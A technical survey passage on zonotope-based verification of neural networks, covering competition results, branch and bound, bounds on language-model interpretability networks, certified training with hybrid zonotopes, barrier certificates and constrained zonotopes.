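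Two tools built mainly on zonotopes, PyRAT and the Technical University of Munich's CORA, have done well in competitions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranks PyRAT third and CORA fourth of seven tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranks PyRAT third again and CORA sixth of thirteen. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The table gives the results of the tools that use zonotopes and of the two strongest tools whose descriptions do not mention them.

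| Tool | Place 2025 | Place 2026 | Proofs 2026 | Counterexamples 2026 | Part that zonotopes play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | None |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | One of several analyses |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | Main domain |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | None mentioned |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,028 | 963 | Quick first estimates |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 878 | 898 | Main domain |
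| n2v | – | 8 | 632 | 1,045 | One of three set types |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 683 | 695 | Fast first analysis |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances, PyRAT 79% and CORA 53%. More than half of CORA's answers were counterexamples, as were about 40% of PyRAT's. Finding a counterexample requires a search for a bad input, so the column of proofs is the better measure of how well a tool encloses sets.

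CORA's rank also reflects its narrower coverage. It has results for only 13 benchmarks, on which it averaged about 81 points. PyRAT averaged about 76 points over 24 benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN averaged about 98. Missing features, as well as loose enclosures, therefore kept CORA's total down. Its higher average doesn't show that it is stronger than PyRAT, since its team may have picked benchmarks that suit it.

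The share of solved instances is a poor measure of how robust typical networks are, because many benchmark designers choose difficult instances. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, they removed images that CROWN could already handle. Older problems have become much easier. One benchmark consists of 186 properties of small networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. The original verification runs on these properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The time limit in 2026 was 116 seconds.

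### What zonotopes do inside the tools

A single pass through the network leaves many of these properties undecided. The leading tools therefore use branch and bound, which divides each hard problem into easier ones and analyses them separately. They can split the input set, for example by restricting ε₁ to [−1, 0] in one part and [0, 1] in the other. They can also split on an unstable ReLU, assuming its input is non-negative in one part and non-positive in the other. The ReLU is then linear in each part and adds no error.

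For inputs between 0 and 1, the small network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a maximum output of 2, but one DeepZ pass gives an upper bound of 2.5. Splitting the range of x₁ in half and taking the worse of the two bounds lowers this to 7/3 (about 2.33). Splitting instead on the sign of x₁ − x₂, the input to the unstable ReLU, gives the exact maximum with two subproblems, because the output is 2x₁ in one and x₁ + x₂ in the other, and neither can exceed 2. Unlike AI2, branch and bound never rejoins the subproblems, so n unstable ReLUs can lead to as many as 2ⁿ of them.

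PyRAT and CORA both combine zonotopes with this kind of splitting. On small networks, PyRAT splits the input set, using heuristics to choose which input to divide. On large ReLU networks, it splits on neurons and runs the analysis on a graphics processor, although the machine it competed on in 2025 didn't have one. CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time and processes many zonotopes in one batch on a graphics processor. It also shrinks the input set using Koller and colleagues' method of tracing the forbidden outputs back to the input symbols.

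Zonotopes have a smaller role in the other tools. NNV and nnenum mainly use star sets, which are affine forms whose symbols must also satisfy linear constraints. Star sets are tighter than zonotopes, but computing their bounds requires solving linear programs. NNV tries a coarse analysis first, then one that uses zonotopes to estimate neurons' ranges quickly, and finally an exact one if time allows. Its successor n2v offers star sets, zonotopes and boxes. Vibecheck combines zonotopes with star sets, optimised ReLU slopes, integer programming and a fast branch-and-bound solver. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It scored 2,279 points, close to the 2,344 of first-placed α,β-CROWN.

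The competition ranks whole tools, so we can't tell from its results how much of a score comes from zonotopes. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, as they had the year before. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound matters. It uses the same family of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN but never splits a problem, and it produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Some of the difference has other causes, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and α,β-CROWN has further ways of tightening its bounds.

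One benchmark also shows how much proofs about photographs have improved since DeepZ's 50% at δ = 0.006. Its designer trained CIFAR-10 networks for verifiability with a recent method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At δ = 2/255, or about 0.008, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66.0%. At 8/255, a network of the same design classified only 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 35.5%. α,β-CROWN does not use zonotopes, but its results are the standard a zonotope verifier would now have to meet.

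### One layer of a language model at a time

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), by Ladner and Althoff, applies CORA's zonotopes to five language models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters: GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1. The proofs concern only the interpretable networks that imitate parts of these models, not what the models write.

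A language model stores a vector for each word of its input, and each layer updates these vectors. A sparse autoencoder is an interpretable network that reconstructs such a vector from a few active features, each of which should have a meaning people can name. A transcoder is an interpretable network that imitates the part of a layer that processes each word separately. For inputs where the imitation is poor, the named features may be misleading. Ladner and Althoff therefore seek the smallest number D such that the imitation differs from the original by at most D in every coordinate, for all vectors in a given set.

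They built the sets from paraphrases. They chose one word in each of 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles and rewrote the text before that word at three levels: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all content words with synonyms, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. They recorded the chosen word's vector at a given layer for every version and took the smallest box containing those vectors. They held back 200 of the sentences for the tests and used the rest for training experiments.

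CORA then tried to prove that the difference stays below a trial value of D, starting at 100. The search halved D after each success and doubled it after each failure until it had one value that CORA could prove and one that it couldn't, and then it narrowed the gap between them. Each attempt was limited to 10 seconds and each search to 12 attempts. The median time for one sentence and one layer was 1.4 minutes on a laptop with a graphics processor. A separate attack searched the box for the largest difference, so the true D lies between the value the attack found and the one CORA proved.

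For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the proved D was typically below 1. That is a substantial error, because the paraphrases shift the model's own vectors by about as much. Both the proved values and the differences the attack finds rise in later layers, so loose enclosures cannot fully explain the rise in the proved values.

The largest network in the study was the Llama autoencoder, with 131,072 features. It keeps the 32 strongest features for each vector and sets the others to zero, so the verifier has to determine which features could be among the 32. The table shows medians for layer 1.

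| Paraphrase | Difference found by attack | Difference proved as upper limit | Features whose selection is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 | 5,336 |
| All synonyms | 0.097 | 0.727 | 100,559 |
| Sentence rephrased | 0.187 | 1.935 | 131,037 |

The proved limit is about 4 times the attack's value for a single synonym and about 10 times for a rephrased sentence, when nearly every feature is undecided. Ladner and Althoff attribute most of this gap to the enclosure of the selection step, which is looser than the enclosure of an ordinary ReLU.

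The bounds also get worse quickly as the boxes grow. In a separate test on GPT-2's layer 6, where all coordinates could vary by the same amount, the median proved D was 11 for a variation of 0.01, 68 for 0.05, 320 for 0.1 and 51,200 for 0.5. The last value is too large to be useful. Retraining the autoencoder with zonotopes reduced the median by 41% to 71% at the three larger sizes but nearly tripled it at the smallest.

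The experiments also tested whether the most active features stay the same under paraphrasing. A feature is guaranteed to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value, and interval arithmetic is enough to check this. Even with the retrained autoencoders, the check guaranteed only two or three of the original top 20. The models themselves may be part of the reason, since GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

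None of these proofs covers a whole language model. The box at each layer comes from recorded examples, so a sentence outside the sample could produce a vector that the box does not contain. A complete proof would have to start from the set of all permitted sentences and carry it through every layer, including the attention layers, which mix information between words. Ladner and Althoff report that the enclosures often become too loose to be useful as they pass through the layers. They propose proving that each layer maps its own box into the next layer's box, so the proofs form a chain. The boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about 5 at layer 6 of GPT-2.

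*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports stronger results for zonotopes with polynomial terms on the first two layers of GPT-2. At a perturbation of 0.005, the method certified 85.4% of the queries for one property in the first layer, while boxes certified 8.5% and CROWN 0.2%. However, the paper says that an attack found only 44.8% of the queries to be stable. A sound method cannot certify more queries than are stable, so either the two percentages measure different things or one of them is wrong. The paper adds that no attack contradicted an individual certificate, which favours the first explanation.

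### A drone passing through a gate

Zonotopes can also improve a controller's decisions without yet proving that the controlled system is safe. *From Points to Sets* applies them to a drone carrying a hanging load through a narrow gate. An encoder network compresses the 16 numbers that describe the drone and its load into 8. Three linear functions of these 8 numbers score the vertical clearance, the sideways clearance and the swing of the load, and a negative score means danger. The sensors are inexact, so the controller encloses all the states the drone could be in with a zonotope, passes it through the encoder and acts on the lowest possible scores.

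With this method, the drone passed the gate without a collision in all five attempts. It succeeded in one of five attempts when the controller scored only the estimated state, and in two when it subtracted a fixed safety margin. A fixed margin worked badly because the difference between the estimated score and the lowest score varied by a factor of up to 12 across the three functions. In 4.1% of the evaluations, the estimated state looked safe but the zonotope contained a state with a negative score.

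Five attempts per method are too few for a reliable success rate. The zonotope calculation is sound for the encoder, but a guarantee for the drone also depends on a learned model that predicts how the 8 numbers will change. The guarantee holds only if the controller's safety margin exceeds the effect of that model's worst error. The margin fell short for all three functions, by 2.33, 1.48 and 0.67.

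## What does a zonotope gain from an added box, and can networks be trained with it?

"Hybrid zonotope" here means a zonotope with an added interval error for each neuron, as in DiffAI, the training system of Mirman and colleagues. The term has an unrelated meaning in control theory, where it refers to a constrained zonotope in which some noise symbols may only be −1 or 1.

The added box keeps the analysis small, whereas a plain zonotope gains a generator at every unstable ReLU. This growth is a burden even when a verifier analyses each image once, and a greater one in training, which repeats the analysis many times for each training image.

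### A generator matrix that never grows

For n neurons and m shared noise symbols, a hybrid zonotope is the set

{c + diag(b)β + Gε : β ∈ [−1, 1]ⁿ, ε ∈ [−1, 1]ᵐ}.

The vector b has no negative entries, and diag(b) is the matrix with b on its diagonal. Neuron i therefore has the form cᵢ + bᵢβᵢ + Σⱼ Gᵢⱼεⱼ, and no other neuron contains βᵢ. Its range is cᵢ ± (bᵢ + Σⱼ|Gᵢⱼ|). The set is a plain zonotope if b is zero and a box if G has no columns.

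Goubault and Putot introduced such forms in 2008, calling them perturbed affine forms, to analyse program loops. One of their examples is a filter that computes each output from its last two outputs and three inputs between 0 and 1. After many passes, the range of the output settles at about [−1.091, 2.757]. But the output can reach 2.824 on pass 8 and −1.121 on pass 13, so the final affine form does not cover every value in the loop. Goubault and Putot therefore enclosed the union of several affine forms in a single form with an extra error term. Each variable has its own copy of this error. When the analysis adds two variables, it adds the sizes of their errors, and when it negates a variable, it leaves the size unchanged.

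The same rules give the transformer for an affine layer. If the layer computes Mx + d, the new hybrid zonotope has

centre Mc + d, box part |M|b and generator matrix MG,

where |M| holds the absolute values of the weights. The centre and the generators change exactly as in a plain zonotope, while the box part follows interval arithmetic. Output i receives the error Σ Mᵢⱼbⱼβⱼ, and the analysis keeps only its radius, Σ|Mᵢⱼ|bⱼ. Two outputs that receive the same βⱼ have correlated errors, and the rule discards that correlation.

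At an unstable ReLU, every rule considered so far has the form y = λx + a + aη, with a slope λ, an error size a and a new symbol η. A plain zonotope stores a in a new column. A hybrid zonotope adds it to the box part:

cᵢ becomes λcᵢ + a, bᵢ becomes λbᵢ + a, and row i of G is multiplied by λ.

DiffAI's hSwitch and hSmooth use the zSwitch and zSmooth rules but store the error this way. For example, let x = 0.4β + 0.6ε₁, which ranges over [−1, 1]. hSmooth has λ = 0.5 and a = 0.5 on this range, so it gives y = 0.5 + 0.7β + 0.3ε₁. The matrix G keeps the m columns it had at the input, no matter how many ReLUs follow.

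### What the box part loses

Suppose x has radius 1, all of it in b, and a layer copies x to two neurons. Each copy has a box part of 1, and the analysis treats the two errors as independent. If a later layer subtracts one copy from the other, |M|b gives a radius of 1 + 1 = 2, although the true difference is 0. If the radius were in G instead, the computed difference would be 0. For x = 0.4β + 0.6ε₁, the 0.6ε₁ terms cancel but the box parts add, so the difference has radius 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

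So an error in b reduces precision only later, if several neurons use it and the network then recombines them. The network from the earlier examples, with hidden neurons x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, shows this. Let r₁ and r₂ be its ReLU outputs, and suppose that the network adds them and a skip connection then subtracts r₂. The result is r₁, which lies between 0 and 2. The table gives the computed range for each shape, with DeepZ's slope and error for both zonotopes. It also gives the storage for ConvSuper's second layer if every ReLU in the first layer is unstable.

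| Shape | Numbers stored per neuron | ConvSuper, second layer | Range of r₁ + r₂ − r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zonotope | 1 + m + unstable ReLUs so far | 379 million | [0, 2] |
| Hybrid zonotope | 2 + m | 13.3 million | [−0.5, 2.5] |
| Box | 2 | 34,000 | [−1, 3] |

In the plain zonotope, both the dependence on the inputs and the error symbol of r₂ cancel. In the hybrid zonotope, only the dependence on the inputs cancels, so the error of 0.25 counts twice, and in the box neither cancels.

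Some networks repeat one layer until its output settles, like the loops in Goubault and Putot's work. To analyse such a network, a verifier has to check whether a new shape lies inside an earlier one, which takes a lot of computation for general zonotopes. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* makes this check fast with a variant called CH-Zonotope, which requires the generator matrix to be invertible, a condition most hybrid zonotopes don't meet.

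### Moving errors into and out of the box

The analysis can also convert one kind of error into the other. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019) added this conversion to DiffAI as "abstract layers", which change the analysis but have no effect when the network runs on an ordinary input.

A correlation layer sets the entry of b for each selected neuron to zero and gives that neuron a new column in G with the same radius. The set of points stays the same, but later layers can now cancel these errors. In the copying example, a correlation layer before the copy makes the difference exactly 0. A decorrelation layer removes columns of G and adds their absolute values to b, like the boxing step in Girard's order reduction. One simple heuristic correlates the k neurons with the largest upper bounds. Another, for decorrelation, keeps the k columns with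 the largest sums of absolute entries.

### A loss computed from a shape

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on the training images. If the scores are z₁, z₂, … and the correct label is y, the usual cross-entropy loss is

ln(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − z_y)),

where the sum runs over the wrong labels j. Certified training replaces each difference zⱼ − z_y by its largest value over the output shape. For a hybrid zonotope, that value is

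cⱼ − c_y + bⱼ + b_y + Σ|Gⱼₖ − G_yₖ|.

The loss rises with every difference, so the result is at least as large as the loss on any permitted image. Adversarial training uses the loss on images that an attack finds, which may be lower than the worst-case loss.

Suppose there are two labels, and the wrong label's score minus the correct label's is −2 at the centre of the shape, where the loss is 0.13. If the difference has radius 1, its worst value is −1 and the loss there is 0.31. If the radius is 3, the worst value is 1 and the loss is 1.31, even though the network classifies the original image correctly. The optimiser can reduce this loss by moving the centre or shrinking the radius.

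The bounds are computed from the weights using sums, products, quotients, absolute values and maxima. Standard software can differentiate these operations except at kinks and jumps, so training can follow the gradient as usual. DiffAI's first version replaced cross-entropy with a hinge loss, which stops penalising an image once its worst margin is good enough.

Training and testing can use different shapes, because a proof depends only on the final weights. In 2018, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev trained networks with boxes and then tested them with the more precise hSwitch. The 2019 experiments took a similar approach on much larger networks. Training started with boxes, and most networks had only one abstract layer, which correlated all neurons just before the last affine layer. That layer lets errors cancel when the analysis subtracts the final scores. The tests used hybrid zonotopes on all 10,000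 CIFAR-10 test images, at δ = 8/255.

| Network | Neurons | Classified correctly | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| SkipNet-18 | 558,000 | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-Large | 639,000 | 38.1% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 748,000 | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 967,000 | 36.4% | 21.9% |

DenseNet-100 was so large that Mirman and colleagues could test it only with boxes. This kind of training works on networks with close to a million neurons, but the results don't show that the extra size helps, since the smallest network did best on both measures. Training on the full box around each image failed on SkipNet-18, which reached only 10.2% accuracy, the level expected from guessing. The successful runs used smaller boxes at random positions inside the permitted region and combined the loss on these boxes with the loss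 on single images.

Adding further abstract layers had mixed effects. With one training method, a few carefully placed layers raised the share of proofs on ResNet-Tiny from 17.7% to 19.6%, but also raised the time per pass over the training data from 130 to 220 seconds. A setup with more abstract layers took 345 seconds per pass and reached 19.2%. On SkipNet-18, combining abstract layers with an extra loss inside the network lowered the share of proofs from 20.5% to 18.5% but raised accuracy by a point.

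### Why do boxes train better networks?

Training with a tighter shape has mostly given worse results in experiments, even though the loss is closer to the true worst case. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same networks with five kinds of bounds and tested each network with the bounds used to train it. One of the five, hBox, is a hybrid zonotope that applies the zBox rule to every unstable ReLU. CROWN-IBP uses boxes for the ranges inside the network and CROWN for the final bounds.

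To measure tightness, they plotted the share of images proved robust at each δ for one ordinary network. The tightness score is the area under this curve. The other columns give the share of images proved robust after training, for convolutional networks at δ = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Bounds | Tightness | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Continuous | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | Yes | No |
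| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | No | No |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | No | Yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | Yes | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory | No | Yes |

Boxes gave the best result in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP beat them by 0.7 percentage points.

Jovanović and colleagues prove that hBox is strictly tighter than boxes, so it can prove everything that a box analysis can prove about the same network. The best weights for hBox must therefore do at least as well as the best weights for boxes. Since training with hBox gave worse results, the optimiser must have failed to find the best weights for hBox.

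They attribute the failure to two properties of the loss, one of which is discontinuity. For example, suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w) for an input x between −1 and 1, and the output is their difference, which is always 0. For w between −1 and 1, both ReLUs are unstable, and hBox gives each an independent range of [0, 1 + w]. The lower bound on the output is then −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 the ReLUs become stable, both neurons get the form x + 1, and the lower bound jumps to 0. An optimiser that uses only the slope just before the jump would lower w to improve the bound, moving away from the better value at w = 1. DeepZ's lower bound in this example is −(1 − w²)/2, which reaches 0 at w = 1 without a jump.

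The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bounds become as the weights change. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, each bound is a function of the distance moved. For boxes and hBox, this function has polynomial pieces of degree 1. DeepZ's slope u/(u − l) is a quotient of two bounds, and later layers multiply and add such quotients. For a network with two ReLU layers and M neurons in every layer, the degree can be as high as 6M², or 60,000 for M = 100. Such functions can have many local optima where the optimiser gets stuck. By the same reasoning, hSmooth avoids hBox's jumps but not DeepZ's sensitivity, because it has the same slope as DeepZ.

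This explanation fits the table, since only boxes have neither problem, but it doesn't predict how the other methods rank. hBox did much better than DeepZ on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10, and Jovanović and colleagues say that how much each property matters may depend on the setting. They also tried to repair the bounds by changing the lines around each ReLU, but removing one problem often made another worse, and none of the repaired versions beat boxes.

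### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima in the loss cause the problem, smoothing the loss should help tighter bounds more than boxes. Balauca, Müller and colleagues tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024). They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over small random Gaussian changes to those weights, and proved that the averaged loss is continuous and has shallower local optima. Their first method, PGPE, estimates which way to move the weights by comparing the loss at many pairs of opposite random changes, so it doesn't need the gradient of the bounds.

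The table shows the share of MNIST images on which a small convolutional network was proved robust. An exact branch-and-bound verifier checked all the networks, so the results do not depend on how tight the training bounds would be if they were used for verification.

| Bounds in training | δ = 0.1, ordinary | δ = 0.1, smoothed | δ = 0.3, ordinary | δ = 0.3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 91.2% | 87.0% | 77.2% | 74.0% |
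| hBox | 88.2% | 90.6% | 57.9% | 70.5% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.8% | 90.2% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| CROWN | 90.0% | 91.5% | 66.7% | 74.3% |

Smoothing improved training with all three tighter bounds and worsened it with boxes, as expected from the explanation. At δ = 0.3 it raised hBox by almost 13 points. But ordinary training with boxes still gave the best result at that δ and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Balauca and colleagues suggest that training against large perturbations requires the stronger restraint that loose bounds put on the network, though they say the puzzle may have other causes too.

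PGPE is too slow for larger networks. A second method, RGS, averages the gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights, which takes only twice as much computation as ordinary training. With RGS and CROWN's bounds, 59.3% of CIFAR-10 images were proved robust at δ = 2/255 on a network with 1.25 million parameters, compared with 56.4% for MTL-IBP, a leading method that uses boxes. MTL-IBP reached 63.2% on a network with 17 million parameters, which was too large to train with CROWN's bounds, so a larger network can make up for looser bounds.

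Boxes are still the standard choice for certified training, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes to how easy they are to optimise. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places them at the core of all recent leading methods. However, those methods no longer train on the full box, because its loose bounds force the network to be too simple. SABR passes a smaller box through the network, and MTL-IBP combines the box loss with the loss on attacked images. Neither loss is a sound bound on the worst case, but the proofs are still valid because a separate verifier produces them after training.

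### Training with the whole zonotope

DiffAI's loss depends only on the worst value of each score difference. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff instead penalise the size of the whole output zonotope. If it has centre c and an n-row generator matrix G, their loss is

(1 − τ) · (ordinary loss at c) + (τ/δ) · (1/n)√(Σ Gᵢⱼ²).

The last factor, called the F-radius, is a substitute for the volume, which is much harder to compute. The weight τ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

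The derivative with respect to G is a multiple of G itself. Each output point c + Gε therefore has its own gradient, made up of the ordinary gradient at the centre and a part proportional to Gε. A step against the second part pulls the point towards the centre, more strongly the further out it is. The method carries this set of gradients backwards through the layers as another zonotope. It uses zonotopes without a box part, so a training step takes more computation than an ordinary one by a factor of roughly the number of generators.

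A small output zonotope does not guarantee a correct label. Scaling all the scores down would shrink the zonotope without making any image more robust, and only the accuracy term counteracts this. The F-radius also includes the zonotope's size in directions that do not affect the label.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff compared the method with box training (IBP), SABR and TRADES (a form of adversarial training). They counted an image as proved only if a single zonotope pass succeeded, without branch and bound. They averaged the figures over the best three of five runs.

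| Images and δ | Training | Correct | Correct under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | TRADES | 99.4% | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 97.8% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Set-based | 98.8% | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TRADES | 83.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 46.5% | 42.1% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 54.2% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
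| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Set-based | 63.9% | 55.2% | 37.8% |

Set-based training gave higher accuracy than the two box methods, with and without an attack. On MNIST it also proved more images robust, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it proved 39.6% of images robust, compared with 46.9% for IBP. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in many classes, it proved almost none, compared with 3.7% for SABR.

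How much a single zonotope pass can prove depends on how the network was trained. The MNIST network trained with TRADES resisted the attack on 98.4% of images, but the pass proved robustness for none of them. The network's output enclosures averaged 276 in size, compared with 4.8 for IBP and 1.9 for set-based training.

One test also bears on the puzzle about boxes, because the tighter shape did slightly better without any smoothing. With the set-based loss on MNIST, training with zonotopes led to 96.1% proved, compared with 95.4% for boxes. But the result depended on the enclosure, and with the activation rule of Singh and colleagues, zonotopes averaged only 94.4% and the runs varied widely.

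### Training until the loss is a proof

In some control problems, a finite number of sets covers all the relevant states, so a perfect training loss can be a proof, whereas for an image classifier it proves nothing about images outside the training set. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) use this in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* to show that a physical system never reaches an unsafe state.

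A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

1. B is positive at every unsafe state.
2. B is zero or negative at every initial state.
3. Wherever B is zero, B is decreasing as the system moves.

To become unsafe, the system would have to pass through a state where B = 0 and continue to positive values, which the third condition rules out. For example, suppose a quantity x changes at the rate −x, starts between −1 and 1, and is unsafe between 2 and 3. The function B(x) = x − 1.5 is at least 0.5 on the unsafe states and at most −0.5 on the initial ones. It is zero only at x = 1.5, where it falls at a rate of 1.5.

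In their method, B is a small neural network. The analysis encloses the unsafe and initial states in zonotopes and passes these through B, and the loss measures how far the computed bounds are from meeting the first two conditions. For the third, the analysis must enclose all states where B = 0. It splits the state space repeatedly and discards parts where B cannot be zero, using the shared noise symbols to trace the condition B = 0 back to the inputs. It then bounds the rate of change of B on each remaining part. Training stops when the total loss reaches zero, which proves all three conditions because all the bounds are sound.

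Earlier tools such as FOSSIL train a candidate on sample points, pass it to a separate verifier and retrain it if the verifier finds a counterexample. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared set-based training with FOSSIL on 13 systems with two to nine variables, with ten runs each. Set-based training succeeded in every run, while FOSSIL succeeded in every run on ten systems and in 70% to 90% of runs on the other three. Set-based training was faster on nine systems. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 1.0 second on average and FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds. On a two-variable system with exponential terms, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19 seconds.

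The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network and enough splitting for each system. On a three-variable system, a network with eight hidden neurons succeeded in all ten runs with two of the four splitting schemes tested, but in none with the scheme with only one round of splits. On the exponential system, the simplest network failed under every scheme tested.

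## What do constraints, binary symbols and polynomial terms add?

A plain zonotope is always convex and symmetric, and both restrictions reduce precision at an unstable ReLU. Adding linear constraints on the noise symbols allows asymmetric shapes. Adding symbols that can only be −1 or 1, or products of symbols, also allows shapes that are not convex. With any of these extensions, summing the absolute values of the coefficients no longer gives the exact range of a neuron, so the verifier needs a method that takes more computation.

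An earlier example helps compare these extensions. Two ReLUs receive the same input x = ε₁, which ranges over [−1, 1]. Their outputs are always equal, but DeepZ gives each its own error symbol, so it can only bound their difference within [−0.5, 0.5].

### Constrained zonotopes

A constrained zonotope is the set

{c + Gε : ε ∈ [−1, 1]ᵖ, Aε + b ≥ 0}.

Each row of A and b gives one linear constraint on the noise symbols. Because all neurons share the symbols, a constraint from one neuron can narrow the range of another.

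In PyRAT, Lemesle and colleagues use this extension to tighten DeepZ's treatment of the ReLU. The affine form of the output stays as it was, and each unstable ReLU adds the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. For x = ε₁, DeepZ's form is y = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂. Substituting the forms and multiplying by 4 gives

1 + 2ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ 0
1 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ 0,

which together mean ε₂ ≥ 2|ε₁| − 1. When x is −1 or 1, ε₂ must be 1, so y has its correct value of 0 or 1. When x is 0, ε₂ is free and y can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The constraints have cut the parallelogram down to the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The triangle's upper edge needs no constraint because the parallelogram already has the same one.

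Control theorists usually write the constraints as equations, Aε = b. Adding a symbol turns an inequality into an equation. The left side of the first inequality above lies between −2 and 4 before the constraint applies, so the inequality holds exactly when 1 + 2ε₁ + ε₂ = 2 + 2ε₃ for some ε₃ in [−1, 1]. Constrained zonotopes can represent every bounded convex polytope (Koeln, Bird and colleagues, 2023, *zonoLAB*).

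Constraints also solve the problem zonotopes have with tests in programs. In their 2013 paper, Goubault and Putot take a variable x = 2 + ε₁ and a branch that runs only if x ≤ 2. They keep the affine form unchanged and add the constraint ε₁ ≤ 0. If the branch computes x², this constraint narrows the range of the earlier form 4.5 + 4ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ from [0, 9] to [0, 5]. They narrow it further to [0.75, 4] by approximating the square around the midpoint of the remaining values of ε₁. The true range is [1, 4].

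A verifier that splits on a ReLU can likewise add the constraint x ≥ 0 in one subproblem and x ≤ 0 in the other. Unlike AI2's meet, this introduces no spurious points and preserves the meaning of the symbols.

### The cost of a range

The verifier now has to solve one linear program to find a neuron's smallest value and another to find its largest. It needs these ranges at every ReLU and at the output. If every ReLU in the first layer of ConvSuper, the 88,500-unit network from the DeepZ experiments, were unstable, exact ranges for the second layer would take 33,856 linear programs, each with 22,416 symbols and 43,264 constraints.

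Lemesle and colleagues add that standard solvers often ignore rounding errors, so their answers may not be sound. PyRAT instead computes a bound that is valid even if the optimisation stops early. Let a neuron have the form β + Σαⱼεⱼ, and let constraint k be bₖ + ΣAₖⱼεⱼ ≥ 0. Choose a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 for each constraint, and subtract λₖ times its left side from the neuron's form. Wherever the constraints hold, this can only lower the value. The verifier can then ignore the constraints and use the ordinary zonotope formula, which gives

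minimum ≥ β − Σₖ λₖbₖ − Σⱼ |αⱼ − Σₖ λₖAₖⱼ|.

With the best multipliers, the two sides are equal. PyRAT searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent.

Take y − 0.8x from the discussion of slopes, whose true minimum is 0. DeepZ's form is 0.25 − 0.3ε₁ + 0.25ε₂, with a minimum of −0.3. Subtracting λ times y − x = 0.25 − 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ leaves

0.25(1 − λ) + (0.5λ − 0.3)ε₁ + 0.25(1 − λ)ε₂.

For λ between 0 and 1, the bound is −|0.5λ − 0.3|, which rises from −0.3 at λ = 0 to its maximum of 0 at λ = 0.6. DeepZ can also reach 0 here, but only by changing the slope of the ReLU enclosure, which affects every other output. Multipliers leave the zonotope unchanged, so the verifier can choose different ones for each bound.

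Constraints shrink each neuron's enclosure to the triangle, but they don't tighten the bound on the difference between the two identical ReLUs, because the neurons' error symbols can still vary independently. When ε₁ = 0, one output can be 0.5 while the other is 0, so the difference still ranges over [−0.5, 0.5].

### Star sets

Star sets, the main shape in the verifiers NNV and nnenum, are nearly the same as constrained zonotopes. A constrained zonotope always keeps each symbol between −1 and 1, while a star set has only the limits that its constraints impose. Rescaling the symbols turns any bounded star set into a constrained zonotope.

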